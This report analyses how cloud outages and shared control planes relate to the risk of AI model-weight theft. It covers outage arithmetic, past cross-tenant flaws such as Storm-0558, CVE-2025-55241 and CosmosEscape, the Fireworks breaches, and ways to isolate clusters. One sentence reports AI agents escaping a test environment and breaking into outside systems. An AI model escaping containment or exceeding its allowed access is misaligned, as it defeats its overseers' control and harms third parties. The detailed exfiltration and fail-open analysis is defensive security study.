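Without spares, the first failure stops the run until launches work again, so both clusters sit idle for most of the outage. Five spares would cover the average number of failures in the smaller cluster, but because the number varies, they would be enough only about 70% of the time. Ten would be enough 99% of the time. This is very cheap compared with the 50% more servers that the website had to pay for to survive the loss of a zone, but those servers protect the website against losing a third of its machines at once, while the cluster's spares only protect it against individual breakdowns.

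Some of the assumptions are pessimistic. EC2 launches didn't fail completely for all 14 hours. Counting only the first 10 hours and 48 minutes, until new servers reliably had a network connection again, lowers the averages to 3.5 and 21 failures. Many faults also don't require a new server. AWS's *Manually replace or reboot a node* recommends replacing a node when its hardware is failing or a reboot can't fix the problem.

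Rebooting might not have been a reliable alternative in October 2025, though. Once the lease on a physical machine expired, its virtual servers couldn't change state until EC2 renewed the lease, and AWS counts reboots among the state changes it tracks through these leases. This seems to conflict with the AWS whitepaper's claim that a server can reboot without the control plane.

Other assumptions are optimistic. A replacement server isn't necessarily ready when it starts. With HyperPod's deep health checks on, it spends about two hours in stress tests, according to AWS's *Suggested resilience configurations*. Restarting from a checkpoint also takes time, and the run has to repeat any work done since the last save. At one failure every half hour, these losses add up quickly even with plenty of spares.

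Automatic repair could also cause problems when replacement nodes are unavailable. HyperPod can automatically reboot or replace faulty nodes, and AWS recommends this setting in *Automatic node recovery*. According to AWS, a related feature called auto-resume restarts a failed job from its last checkpoint after the faulty nodes have been replaced. In October 2025, failed health checks led AWS's automation to terminate some of the servers behind its Lambda service while new launches were still impaired, which left parts of Lambda short of capacity. An operator who knows that launches are failing may do better to turn off automatic replacement and use the spare nodes first.

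The spare servers have to be running already, with testing finished and software installed. Even then, they only remove the need to launch a server. Before a spare can join the run, the cluster manager has to assign work to it, and the spare has to read the checkpoint from storage with valid credentials.

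## Does dependence that causes an outage also give access to secrets?

Large outages suggest a worrying argument about AI clusters:

1. A large outage shows that many supposedly separate workloads depend on one shared system.
2. Clusters that hold model weights depend on shared systems of the same kind.
3. Whoever controls a system that a cluster depends on can read, change or take what the cluster holds.
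4. So whoever controls those shared systems can take the weights.

The outages of 2025 and 2026 support the first premise well. The second is probably true, although the evidence for the largest clusters comes mostly from how ordinary cloud services work. The third, that a dependence that causes an outage also gives access to secrets, is false as it stands, since an electricity company can stop a cluster but can't read anything on it. An outage shows that a cluster needs a service to keep running, not that the service has the authority a thief would need to reach the cluster's secrets.

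The difference between being able to cause an outage and having access to secrets is easy to miss because the word "depend" covers both. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects A's. Dependability includes availability (readiness to deliver correct service) and integrity (the absence of improper alterations). For security, the paper adds confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. It defines trust as "accepted dependence", so a customer who trusts a provider may have accepted several different risks at once.

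The argument works with a weaker third premise, that whoever controls *some* of these systems can take the weights. But identifying those systems takes more evidence than the outage alone.

### Uptime and the chance of theft

The two kinds of dependence give two lists. Let D be the services a cluster needs in order to run. Let T be the services that could read its secrets, change them or grant access to them. If the services in D fail independently of one another, the cluster's uptime is the product of theirs:

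uptime = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

Here each *a* is the fraction of the time that one service in D works. AWS's *Availability*, a page of design advice, gives this rule for "hard" dependencies, whose interruption directly interrupts whatever relies on them. For T, let each *c* be the chance that an attacker takes over one service in a given year. If these risks are also independent, then:

chance of compromise = 1 − (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₘ)

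A cluster might need five services: identity, server launches, DNS, decryption keys and storage. If each works 99.99% of the time, each is down for about 53 minutes a year. The cluster then works 99.95% of the time and is down for about 4.4 hours a year.

Suppose three services could expose the weights: identity, storage (if it can decrypt its own files) and a backup system with copies of the checkpoints. If each had a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the total risk would be about 1.5% a year. The 0.5% is only an illustration, because nobody publishes yearly risks of compromise for such services.

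Identity and storage are in both lists, but the backup system is only in T because training can continue without it. Adding another service that the cluster needs but that has no access to the weights would raise downtime to about 5.3 hours without changing the risk of theft. Adding a second backup system would raise the risk of theft to about 2% without changing downtime. A perfect record of past outages would therefore help to estimate downtime but not the risk of theft.

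The theft of model weights is also permanent, unlike downtime, which ends when the services recover. At a 1.5% chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in five years is about 7%.

Redundancy can improve availability while increasing the risk of theft. AWS calculates that two independent components, each available 99.9% of the time, provide 99.9999% availability if either is enough. But if a developer keeps a full copy of the weights in each of two places, a thief needs to get into only one. If the risk of theft is 0.5% at each place, the total risk is about 1%, compared with 0.5% for a single copy. Avižienis and colleagues list availability and confidentiality among the attributes that can conflict.

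### Why independence fails

Both formulas assume that each service fails or is compromised independently of the others, which is often untrue of cloud services. In October 2025, one empty DNS record disrupted server launches, IAM and many other services. Avižienis and colleagues describe common-mode failures, in which components fail together although designers had assumed they would fail separately.

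Shared causes can lower the totals. If the five services always failed at the same time, the cluster would be down for 53 minutes a year instead of 4.4 hours. If a break-in at one of the three trusted services always meant a break-in at all three, the chance of theft would be 0.5% instead of 1.5%.

But this holds only if the figures for the individual services are right, and they are probably too low, because each service inherits the risks of everything that has authority over it. Suppose a help desk can reset the password of an administrator who controls all three services, and attackers have a 2% chance each year of fooling the help desk into doing so. Each service then has a yearly risk of at least 2%.

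Shared causes also weaken layered protection. Suppose the storage service can't decrypt its own files because a separate service holds the keys, so a thief has to break into both. If each service has an independent 0.5% risk of a break-in per year, the chance that both are broken into in the same year is 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. But if one administrator's login opens both services and has a 0.5% yearly risk of being compromised, the chance is at least 0.5%, which is 200 times as high.

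AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that the uptime formula gives an order of magnitude at best, partly because services often do better than their published targets. They can also do much worse. A single 14-hour failure, about as long as the trouble with EC2 launches in October 2025, uses up all the downtime that a 99.99% target allows over 16 years.

The risk of compromise is harder to estimate because attackers choose their targets. The textbook *Schneider on Security* contrasts attacks, which respond to incentives, with component failures caused by natural events such as thunderstorms. Holding the weights of a leading AI model makes a storage service more likely to attract a skilled intruder, but no more likely to lose power. An intruder who fails at one service can also try another.

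### Which components can expose the weights

The table sorts components by what happens when they fail and what an attacker could gain by controlling them. The last column covers only model weights.

| Component | Effect of a failure | What control of it offers | Authority over weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Machines stop | Downtime | None |
| DNS record | Programs can't find a service | Redirected connections, usually unreadable | Little, if encryption works |
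| EC2's server lease manager | No new servers on machines without a lease | Disruption, possibly more | Unknown |
| IAM | Failed sign-ins and permission changes | New permissions | Yes |
| Edge network such as Front Door | Users can't reach a website or chatbot | Users' requests and the replies | Not directly |
| Key service | Programs can't decrypt files | Decryption of files obtained elsewhere | Yes, combined with access to the files |
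| Signing key for logins | Logins fail if the key is lost | Forged logins | Yes, if a login gives access to the weights |

An attacker who changes a DNS record can send a program to the wrong machine. But on an encrypted connection, that machine has to prove its identity with a certificate for the name the program requested. An impostor normally doesn't have one, so a program that checks certificates will refuse to connect. However, the organisations that issue certificates often accept control of a domain's DNS records as proof of owning the domain, so an attacker who controlled the records for long enough might obtain a valid certificate. The DynamoDB record in the October 2025 outage didn't give anyone this opportunity, because it was empty.

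The lease manager is harder to classify. Someone who could only alter leases could block launches but would learn nothing about a server's contents. But the lease manager also manages the physical machines, so an intruder who took it over might be able to send them commands. The danger depends on which commands the machines accept, and AWS's report doesn't cover that.

IAM can both cause an outage and give access to secrets. Its problems in October 2025 made sign-ins and database queries fail, and anyone who controls it can give themselves permission to read stored checkpoints. The sign-in failures came from problems with DynamoDB, but AWS hasn't published enough to tell whether control of DynamoDB would also give access to secrets. If IAM kept permissions in a DynamoDB table and didn't check them for tampering, someone able to edit the table could grant access to almost anything. If the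 table held only temporary data, or if IAM did check its entries, an intruder would gain much less.

Front Door's edge servers also have broad access, but to different secrets. Tiwari and colleagues explain that a visitor's connection ends at the edge server, which has to decrypt the request to apply the website owner's rules. The server also loads the secrets that customers use to sign web addresses, and a signed address can give a visitor temporary access to a private file.

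An attacker who controlled these edge servers could read what people typed into a chatbot and what it answered. The model's weights would normally be on other machines behind them. To reach the weights, the attacker would need a further step, such as stealing an administrator's login as it passed through an edge server, unless the company also distributed its model files through the same network.

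A key service holds the keys that decrypt stored files. Its failure can stop a cluster from reading its own data, but an attacker with only the keys still needs the files. In the formula for T, any one service is enough for a theft, so the formula poorly describes a key service that has no access to storage. It would have to treat storage and the key service as a pair, with both needed for a theft.

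A signing key is different from an encryption key. An identity service uses it to sign statements such as "this person is an administrator", and other systems accept the statement if the signature is valid. Someone with a copy of the key can sign false statements. The original key still works, so the theft causes no outage and no failed logins for customers to report.

### What outages exaggerate and what they miss

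Many customers notice at once when power fails, load balancers are overloaded or DNS records go missing. An intruder could gain little besides downtime from most of these failures. A list of dangerous systems based on outage reports would therefore include many that have almost no access to secrets.

It would also leave out some of the most sensitive ones. AWS calls a dependency "soft" if its loss can go unnoticed or do no harm for a while. A backup system is a soft dependency for a training run because training continues when the nightly copy fails, but the backups may contain every checkpoint. An administrator account that nobody has used for a year can't cause an outage by breaking, but it may still have permission to read everything.

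Outages are more useful for revealing connections unknown outside the provider. In October 2025, customers in every region learned that Redshift looked up IAM users' groups through an interface in Virginia. Group membership commonly helps determine what someone may see, so a false answer from that interface might have given the wrong person access to data. IAM's control plane in Virginia already managed permissions for all the commercial regions, so this dependence gave Virginia no new authority. But a customer who had assumed that everyday queries stayed in Frankfurt now had a reason to ask how Redshift checked the interface's answers.

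### What each way of failing together offers an attacker

Regions can fail together because of a shared service, a copied configuration, a common update or load moved from one region to another. Copied configurations and common updates matter most for security, because both use a system the provider built to deliver changes to every region.

When one channel copies configuration to every region, an intruder who can write to that channel doesn't have to break into each region. Front Door's channel reached every edge site within minutes in October 2025. IAM also copies permissions to every region, so an administrator, or anyone who has stolen the administrator's login, only has to change them once.

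The checks along such a channel may not stop an intruder. Microsoft's ConfigShield looked for errors and delays, but a rule that sent some visitors' requests to an attacker's server might cause neither. Google's June 2025 outage involved even less checking, because the faulty policy reached all regions within seconds. Slower rollouts help against attackers only if someone looks for unauthorised changes during the rollout.

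A shared update can be even more powerful, because new software can do whatever the program it replaces was allowed to do. Front Door's software takes two to three weeks to reach every site, which gives engineers more time to find a problem. But the defect behind Microsoft's November 2026 outage had been on its email gateways for over three months without causing trouble. That defect was an accident, but a deliberate one could stay hidden in the same way if it did nothing until its author triggered it.

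Shared services differ in what an intruder could do with them. An intruder who controlled a shared identity service could grant access to stored weights. The safety filter in front of Google's Gemini models presumably has to read users' requests, so an intruder who controlled it might read them too or let forbidden ones through. The filter doesn't obviously need access to the weights.

When load shifts onto other systems, it mostly gives attackers a chance to cause downtime. ITPro's *Microsoft says latest outage was caused by cyber attack* describes a 2024 case in which a flood of hostile traffic started a Microsoft outage and an error in Microsoft's own defences made it worse. Overloading a server doesn't normally reveal its contents. The main risk to secrets comes from emergency routes. For example, a company that sends visitors straight to its own servers while Front Door is down may also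 be sending them around its firewall.

### Is a crash anything like a break-in?

The strongest objection to drawing security lessons from these outages is that a crash caused by bad data is very far from giving an intruder control. In both October failures at Front Door, customers' changes led to harmful metadata, but Microsoft doesn't report that any customer could read another's traffic. To use such a defect for theft, an attacker would have to know about it, be able to trigger it at will, and gain something more useful from it than a crash. They would then have to get from the edge server to the weights without being noticed.

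The details of the faults mostly support this objection. Google's Service Control crashed because it tried to use a missing value, an error that usually just stops a program. The Front Door bug of 29 October is a little more worrying because it was in the code that counts references to files in memory. Mistakes in reference counting can leave a program using memory it has already released, which attackers have exploited in other software. But Microsoft describes only crashes, and many bugs of this type can't be exploited.

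The strongest reply is that someone with the right access could misuse the channel through its normal functions, without exploiting the crash. The channel that carried the harmful metadata also carries legitimate changes to routing, firewall rules and certificates for hundreds of thousands of customers. On 9 October, Microsoft's engineers sent changes through it during a manual clean-up that bypassed ConfigShield, its main safeguard. An intruder with those engineers' access might have been able to do the same.

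This reply is persuasive about the channel, but it doesn't show how hard it is to get the engineers' access. Microsoft may, for instance, require approval from a second person or restrict such work to special computers. Tiwari and colleagues report that Microsoft has since closed the bypass. ConfigShield is now "always-on", and even internal clean-ups have to pass through the same stages and health checks as ordinary changes. This should stop an engineer from repeating the mistake, but it does less against an intruder whose changes cause no errors.

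The crashes are poor evidence that an outsider could have broken in. The same channels still deserve protection, because they are possible routes to customers' secrets. The length or reach of an outage doesn't show how well providers protect them.

### When revoked permissions keep working

An outage can also help an intruder who already has some access, because the victim may be unable to revoke it. This is a security drawback of static stability. AWS keeps a read-only copy of the permissions in each region, so nobody can correct that copy locally while the region is out of contact with Virginia.

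Suppose a thief has copied the long-term access key of an engineer who is allowed to read checkpoints stored in Frankfurt. The company would normally delete the key or withdraw the engineer's permissions, but the change has to go through the control plane in Virginia to reach Frankfurt. If the control plane is down, the company may not be able to make the change at all. If the control plane works but Frankfurt is cut off from it, the change can succeed in Virginia and have no effect in Frankfurt. In both cases the key may keep working in Frankfurt, and AWS sets no time limit on long-term keys in a cut-off region.

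AWS recommends temporary credentials instead, because they expire. But a cut-off region can still issue new ones for at least 24 hours. Expiry therefore protects mainly against a thief who has stolen only the temporary credentials, and much less against one who also has the long-term key needed to request more.

Other defences may fail at the same time. The company could try to block the thief by changing the storage bucket's access policy, but for S3 this also depends on Virginia. AWS warns that people who use a certain type of hardware key as a second login step may be unable to complete that step during such a failure, which could lock out the administrators trying to respond. The company's best option might be to disable the key that encrypts the checkpoints, because AWS runs its key service separately in each region.

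Even a short delay could matter. The sign-in trouble of October 2025 lasted about an hour and a half, long enough for a thief to copy about 675 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. AWS's report mentions no such theft, and the example assumes that the thief already had a key and that no other control limited the download.

If every region instead stopped accepting requests whenever it lost contact with Virginia, a fault there could stop almost everything AWS runs in its commercial regions. That is probably why AWS accepts the risk of outdated permissions. Some of its systems are stricter, such as the Redshift machines that became unavailable when their credentials expired. Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with them, but they also make legitimate work stop sooner during an outage.

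A similar choice arises when the system behind a security check breaks. The check can "fail open", letting people through when it can't get an answer, or "fail closed", stopping them. AWS had designed its Support Center to fail open if the account subsystem didn't respond, but in October 2025 it in effect failed closed, which was inconvenient but safe. If a check fails open and nothing else does the same job, an attacker may be able to get past it by causing an outage.

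### Losing sight of intruders

Security monitoring is another kind of dependence that neither D nor T captures well. A cluster can run without it, and a system that only collects logs can't grant anyone access to the weights. But while monitoring is down, an intruder may have more time before anyone notices.

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 affected some of its main security products. Microsoft lists Defender, which detects attacks, Purview, which helps companies protect their data, and Intune, which manages employees' computers and phones. Heaton (2026), in *Email stopped for a day*, summarises the effects that Microsoft described:

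- Alerts about data protection may have arrived late.
- Requests to release or delete quarantined email may not have gone through.
- Defender took longer than usual to remove phishing messages after delivery.
- Some users may have seen a "Skip verification" button when a tool for checking links couldn't do its job.

The last of these is a check that fails open, although it leaves the decision to the user.

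Some outside comments suggested a more complete loss. Maundrill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage Set to Ramp up Security Risks to Organizations*, quotes Marie Wilcox of Binalyze, which sells tools for investigating attacks. Wilcox said many security teams would have been locked out of Defender XDR, which combines alerts from different systems, or would have missed alerts sent through Outlook. She said this on 13 November, during the outage and before Microsoft had published a report. Microsoft later described narrower effects, which don't show that Defender stopped detecting attacks altogether.

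A detector is little use if its warning reaches no one. Heaton describes an accident at a German hotel on the second day of the outage, when a faulty system put too much chlorine into a swimming pool. The hotel's monitoring system detected the problem and sent an email alert that never arrived. Paramedics checked more than 15 people, and five went to hospital. A security team that gets its alerts only by email could miss a break-in the same way.

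Monitoring had failed alongside other Microsoft services before:

| Outage | Security tools affected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Defender XDR, Intune, Purview and the Entra identity service | Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025) |
| 29 October 2025 | Sentinel's threat intelligence and a Defender product that looks for exposed systems | Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage* |
| January 2026 | Defender and Purview | TechRadar's *Major Microsoft 365 outage left users without access to emails and files* |

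These lists don't show how badly each tool failed. WPI's *microsoft 365 degraded*, an undated notice from an American university, gives more detail. It describes either another outage or an earlier stage of one of these. Some users could get an error when they opened Defender's incident and alert pages, and some attempts to remove threats could fail. A security team in that position might have trouble both seeing and stopping an attack.

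Security tools can also have the authority to change other systems. Defender can remove messages from people's mailboxes, and Intune can change settings on the computers it manages. An attacker who took over Intune could do far more harm than one who only stopped it from working. If a developer's engineers reach a cluster from laptops managed by Intune, Intune could therefore belong in T even though training doesn't need it.

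*High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* (Jasmin, Armer and Kale, 2026) reports that criminals also used the November outage to target organisations in many industries. According to Heaton, their emails claimed that Microsoft had held back messages and would delete them within 24 hours unless the reader clicked a link. The linked site was probably meant to steal passwords. An outage can therefore lead to stolen access even if the failed system had no authority over anything, because it gives attackers a believable story.

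Wilcox advised companies to treat the hours of an outage as a security incident and review sign-ins, account changes, mailbox rules and activity on individual computers. Wilcox also advised collecting the evidence directly from those computers instead of relying on the platform that had failed. The equivalent for an AI cluster would be to check who read or copied checkpoints during the outage. That is possible only if the machines or the storage system kept those records while central monitoring was down, and AI developers haven't published whether theirs would.

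## Have attackers crossed customer boundaries through shared cloud systems?

Intrusions are better evidence than outages of who can reach customers' data through a shared system. In 2023 a group of spies used one stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations. Researchers have since found flaws in Microsoft's cloud that could have exposed far more customers' data, although Microsoft has found no sign that attackers used them. No one has publicly confirmed a theft of model weights through a cloud provider's control plane. Two break-ins at the AI company Fireworks in October 2026 come closest.

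### The stolen key of 2023

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts in May and June 2023. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group could read some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

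The attackers had one of the keys Microsoft uses to sign login tokens, which identify users to a mail server. With that key, they could create their own tokens without anyone's password.

Microsoft had created that key in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. It should not have given access to government email in 2023, for two reasons.

First, the key was too old. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but the company still replaced its consumer keys by hand, and that year it stopped replacing them altogether after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic warning about old keys, so this one was still valid more than two years later.

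The second is that consumer and business accounts have separate identity systems, and a key from one shouldn't work in the other. At customers' request, Microsoft provided a single place to look up the valid keys of both systems. But it didn't adequately update the code that software uses to tell the two kinds of key apart, so Exchange Online accepted the consumer key for business mailboxes.

Together these mistakes gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account. The number of victims understates that access, since Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 chose its targets selectively to avoid detection. The key could also have opened other applications that accepted consumer accounts or checked tokens badly. This doesn't demonstrate a route to a training cluster, because a token that opens a mailbox doesn't necessarily let its holder manage servers.

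Nobody has established how or when the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory taken when it fails, and that the group had reached the dump through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the announcement until March 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board couldn't determine whether the group had taken other keys.

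The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department had paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to individual mailboxes, and its security team had written an alert for unusual entries. Few if any other victims had that log, and Microsoft couldn't supply them with entries from the weeks before they got access.

A similar theft would probably give an attacker less access at some other providers. The Board reports that Google records as many of the credentials it issues as it can, so a forged one would have no matching record. AWS gives each user separate keys and derives narrow signing keys from them, and each signed request authorises only one specific action. These designs address forged tokens, but the providers could still have some other secret that gives very wide access.

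### A flaw in Entra ID

Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, gives each organisation its own "tenant", a separate set of users, groups and permissions. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that would let an attacker cross the boundary between tenants. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-55241.

Mollema (2025) explains in *One Token to rule them all* that Microsoft's services use a special kind of token to act on a user's behalf when they communicate with one another. An older interface for managing Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. With a token from a test tenant, Mollema could act as any user in another tenant, including a Global Admin, who has full control of it. Customers' own login rules didn't apply to these tokens, so organisations couldn't have protected themselves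 by changing their settings.

Mollema tested the flaw only in tenants available for testing, but concluded that it would have worked against almost every tenant in the world. Within minutes, an attacker could have collected the information needed to compromise most of them. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 10, the highest possible score.

This is much closer to the danger for AI clusters than the stolen email key. Global Admins can grant themselves rights over their organisation's Azure subscriptions, which let them access any resource in those subscriptions. If a developer kept checkpoints in Azure, an intruder posing as its Global Admin could have tried to open them. Success would have depended on what protected the files besides Azure's ordinary permissions, and the largest developers don't publish this.

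Microsoft had a fix in place worldwide on 17 July 2025, three days after Mollema reported the flaw. It added further restrictions on 6 August and published a notice on 4 September. According to BornCity's *Vulnerability CVE-2025-55241 in Entra ID enabled global admin takeover in tenants*, the notice contained few details beyond the assurance that nobody had exploited the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything.

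Microsoft based that assurance on its internal telemetry, which showed no abuse. Customers can check it only in part. Changes made with these tokens usually appeared in the victim's logs, but looked as if a real administrator had made them. An organisation can therefore search for changes it didn't make, but reading left no log entry, so it has to rely on Microsoft's assurance that no outsider read its list of users and permissions.

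Microsoft's separate national clouds may have been partly protected. They have their own signing keys, so Mollema thought an attack from the public cloud was unlikely to work. An attack between two tenants in the same national cloud probably would have worked. Mollema had no access to a national cloud, so couldn't test either attack.

### One key for every Cosmos DB account

Cosmos DB is Microsoft's counterpart to DynamoDB, the database at the centre of the AWS outage. Companies store application data in it, and Microsoft uses it for Teams, Copilot and Entra ID. In November 2025 the cloud security company Wiz, helped by an AI system that searches for vulnerabilities, found that a customer could take over every database in the service.

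Wiz's *CosmosEscape* traces the problem to a gateway that runs customers' queries. The gateway was supposed to confine each query to a restricted environment, but Wiz's researchers escaped it and could run their own code on the gateway. Because the gateway had to open customers' databases, it had access to a signing key that could retrieve the main access key of any customer's Cosmos DB account in any region.

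It also gave access to regional directories of all accounts, so an attacker could have looked up one organisation and gone straight to its databases. Customers who had blocked public internet access to their databases were exposed too, because the gateway itself enforced that restriction.

AWS hasn't disclosed how much control DynamoDB has over its identity service, but Microsoft's case is a little clearer. According to Wiz, the databases that Entra ID and other Microsoft services kept in Cosmos DB were potentially accessible through the same flaw. Wiz doesn't describe what Entra ID stored there, so the flaw might have exposed permissions or only less sensitive records. A service that needs a shared database to keep running may also store secrets in it.

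Microsoft closed the entry point within 48 hours of Wiz's report, but it took until July 2026 to replace the underlying design in all regions and eliminate the signing key. For part of those eight months, an attacker who found another way to the gateway could presumably still have reached the key. Microsoft looked for similar weaknesses and found none. It also found no unauthorised activity in its access logs apart from Wiz's tests.

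Outside specialists disagreed a little about how unusual the flaw was. *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (Satter, 2026) reports that Vaisha Bernard of the Dutch company Eye Security thought a hacker who found it first could have done serious damage. Karl Fosaaen of NetSpi also considered it serious, but cautioned that researchers periodically find such flaws in cloud services. For example, Wiz had already found another flaw in Cosmos DB in 2021. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB*, that flaw exposed the databases of thousands of customers.

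### Flaws at Google and Oracle

Google has had this problem too. The security company Tenable found a flaw in Apigee, the Google service whose badly placed data copies made the London power cut worse. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy* explains that Apigee's analytics system used internal Google accounts with broad access to storage. A customer could trick the system into using that access to read other customers' files and some of Google's own production storage. Engineers call such a system a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who shouldn't have it. Tenable's advisory describes the flaw as critical, but its formal rating is medium.

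Another Google flaw was in Vertex AI Workbench, where developers write and run AI code. Tenable (2026) found that an attacker could take over a user's whole Google Cloud account with very little action by the user, such as opening a page. This is a plausible way to reach an AI developer's files, but it depends on an action by a user with access to them, whereas CosmosEscape needed no action by its victims.

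An older, simpler flaw at Oracle let customers attach other customers' virtual disks to their own servers and read or change the contents, according to TechRadar's *Oracle Cloud admits users could access other customer data*. If a developer had kept checkpoints on such a disk, an intruder could have reached them without any further step, unless the developer had encrypted the files separately.

Some intrusions at AI clouds don't involve the provider's shared systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including one hosted by Modal, a company that rents out computing power for AI. Modal's technology chief told Fortune (2026) that the agents had exploited a security gap in a customer's code and that Modal's platform had no flaw. If that is right, the break-in doesn't show that Modal's other customers were in danger.

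### Has anyone taken model weights this way?

Fireworks AI runs and adapts AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In October 2026, intruders got into its systems twice, once with Fireworks' own credentials and once through a cloud provider.

Fireworks discovered the first break-in on 6 October. Someone had used internal Fireworks credentials to get into a number of customers' accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the break-in affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's notice, describes the incomplete models more precisely as unfinished model weights.

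The second break-in began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Fireworks said the intruders used the provider to reach those machines the next day and ran an unauthorised program on them (quoted in Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). This exposed more customer data, including tens of thousands of files, according to a source cited in the Claims Journal article.

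Within one month, intruders reached an AI company's unfinished weights and also reached its machines through its cloud provider. But the public accounts don't establish that they did both in the same break-in. Claims Journal connects the unfinished models with the first break-in. Greig lists datasets and other AI-related data among what the hackers reached, which could include weights, and 杨 lists the exposed data for both break-ins together.

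The second break-in might not have involved a control plane, even if it did expose weights. Fireworks hasn't named the provider or explained how the intruders used it. The intruders could have taken over the system that manages customers' machines, or found a login for Fireworks' machines in the provider's files.

The intruders probably weren't mainly after the weights. Fireworks attributes the attack to criminals who steal access to AI models and resell it, leaving the victim with the bill. Google's investigators have seen such thefts cost a victim more than $100,000 in a day. A thief can use a model without copying its weights. In the summary, 杨 doesn't identify the models whose weights were exposed or suggest that any belonged to a leading developer.

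The breaches also affected customers of Notion, which makes software for notes and documents and used Fireworks to classify its customers' conversations with AI. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Notion learned on 6 November that customer data might be involved. If the transcripts came from the second break-in, as the timing suggests, some Notion users' privacy depended on a cloud provider that served Fireworks.

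As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone taking model weights through a cloud provider's control plane. This is only moderately reassuring. Fireworks was still investigating when it published its notice in November. Providers also don't always disclose flaws in their own systems when customers have nothing to repair, as the Cyber Safety Review Board complained. And copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never discover the theft.

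A slow theft would be especially hard to notice. An attacker who copied 675 gigabytes over six weeks, as long as Storm-0558 spent in some mailboxes, would need only about 1.5 megabits per second, which is very little compared with the normal traffic of a large data centre.

### Would an outage have revealed the danger?

None of the accounts of these intrusions and flaws mentions an outage caused by the intruders or researchers. This is unsurprising, since a spy who wants to keep reading email needs the mail servers to keep working. At Fireworks, the disruption came from the response. The company temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading some datasets themselves, and Notion switched off the feature that had used Fireworks.

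The table addresses a different question, whether an earlier outage of the same system would have warned anyone. Each answer is an inference from how the system worked.

| Case | Shared system | What an outage could reveal | What it would leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 | Consumer signing keys | Logins fail without valid keys | Business email accepted a consumer key |
| CVE-2025-55241 | Old interface to Entra ID | Which programs still used it | It accepted tokens from other tenants |
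| CosmosEscape | Cosmos DB gateway | Which services needed Cosmos DB | One key opened accounts in every region |
| Apigee flaw | Google's internal analytics | Probably little, since other work could continue | Internal accounts could read other customers' files |
| Oracle flaw | Disk management | Servers needed it to attach disks | It would attach a disk for the wrong customer |
| Fireworks, second break-in | Outside cloud provider | Fireworks' development machines ran there | Those machines gave access to customers' data |

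In most of these cases, an outage could have shown that a system was worth examining, but not how much authority it had. That depended on how widely a key worked or whether a program checked who was making a request. Customers could learn this only from the provider or from someone who tested the boundary.

Cosmos DB kept a separate directory of accounts for each region, but the same signing key opened all of them. If an outage had taken down one directory and left the others running, customers might reasonably have concluded that the regions were well separated. They would have been right about faults, but wrong about an attacker who had the key.

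The Storm-0558 case is the only one in which an outage is known to have contributed to the intrusion. After a 2021 outage drew its attention to the system that managed its consumer signing keys, Microsoft stopped replacing the keys. This removed a cause of downtime but left the 2016 key valid for Storm-0558 to use. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, by hand or automatically.

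## How far can a cluster be separated from shared control planes?

An AI developer can reduce a cluster's dependence on its provider's shared systems in several ways. The cheapest options leave every connection in place and only help the cluster wait out a failure, while the most thorough remove the connections and, with them, the help the provider gave through them. The table lists the options roughly from least to most separation.

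| Option | Availability dependence | Authority dependence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare servers and regional addresses | Lower | Unchanged | Idle hardware |
| Cells | Lower | Lower only if each cell has its own keys | More copies of each service to run |
| Keys the customer holds | Higher, because the key system must work too | Lower for stored files | Running a reliable key system |
| Hardware that encrypts data in use | Unchanged or slightly higher | Lower for running machines | New trust in the chip maker |
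| Separate partition | Lower on other partitions, unchanged within its own | Lower for accounts, much less so for software | Missing features, smaller teams |
| Disconnected region or site | Much lower | Much lower, except through updates and staff | Slower patches, more staff |

### Spare servers and regional addresses

Ten idle servers would probably have been enough to keep a 16,384-GPU training run going for 14 hours without launching new ones. Using regional addresses costs even less, because the customer only has to configure its programs to request credentials from the region they run in rather than from a default address that may send requests to Virginia.

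Neither measure helps if the customer needs the broken system to switch over. BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape* ranks customers' designs by this test. A company with servers in several zones still relies on one region's control plane. A company with data and templates in a second region may still have to launch servers, change permissions or edit DNS records before it can switch to that region. Only designs with everything already running elsewhere or a fallback outside AWS pass the test.

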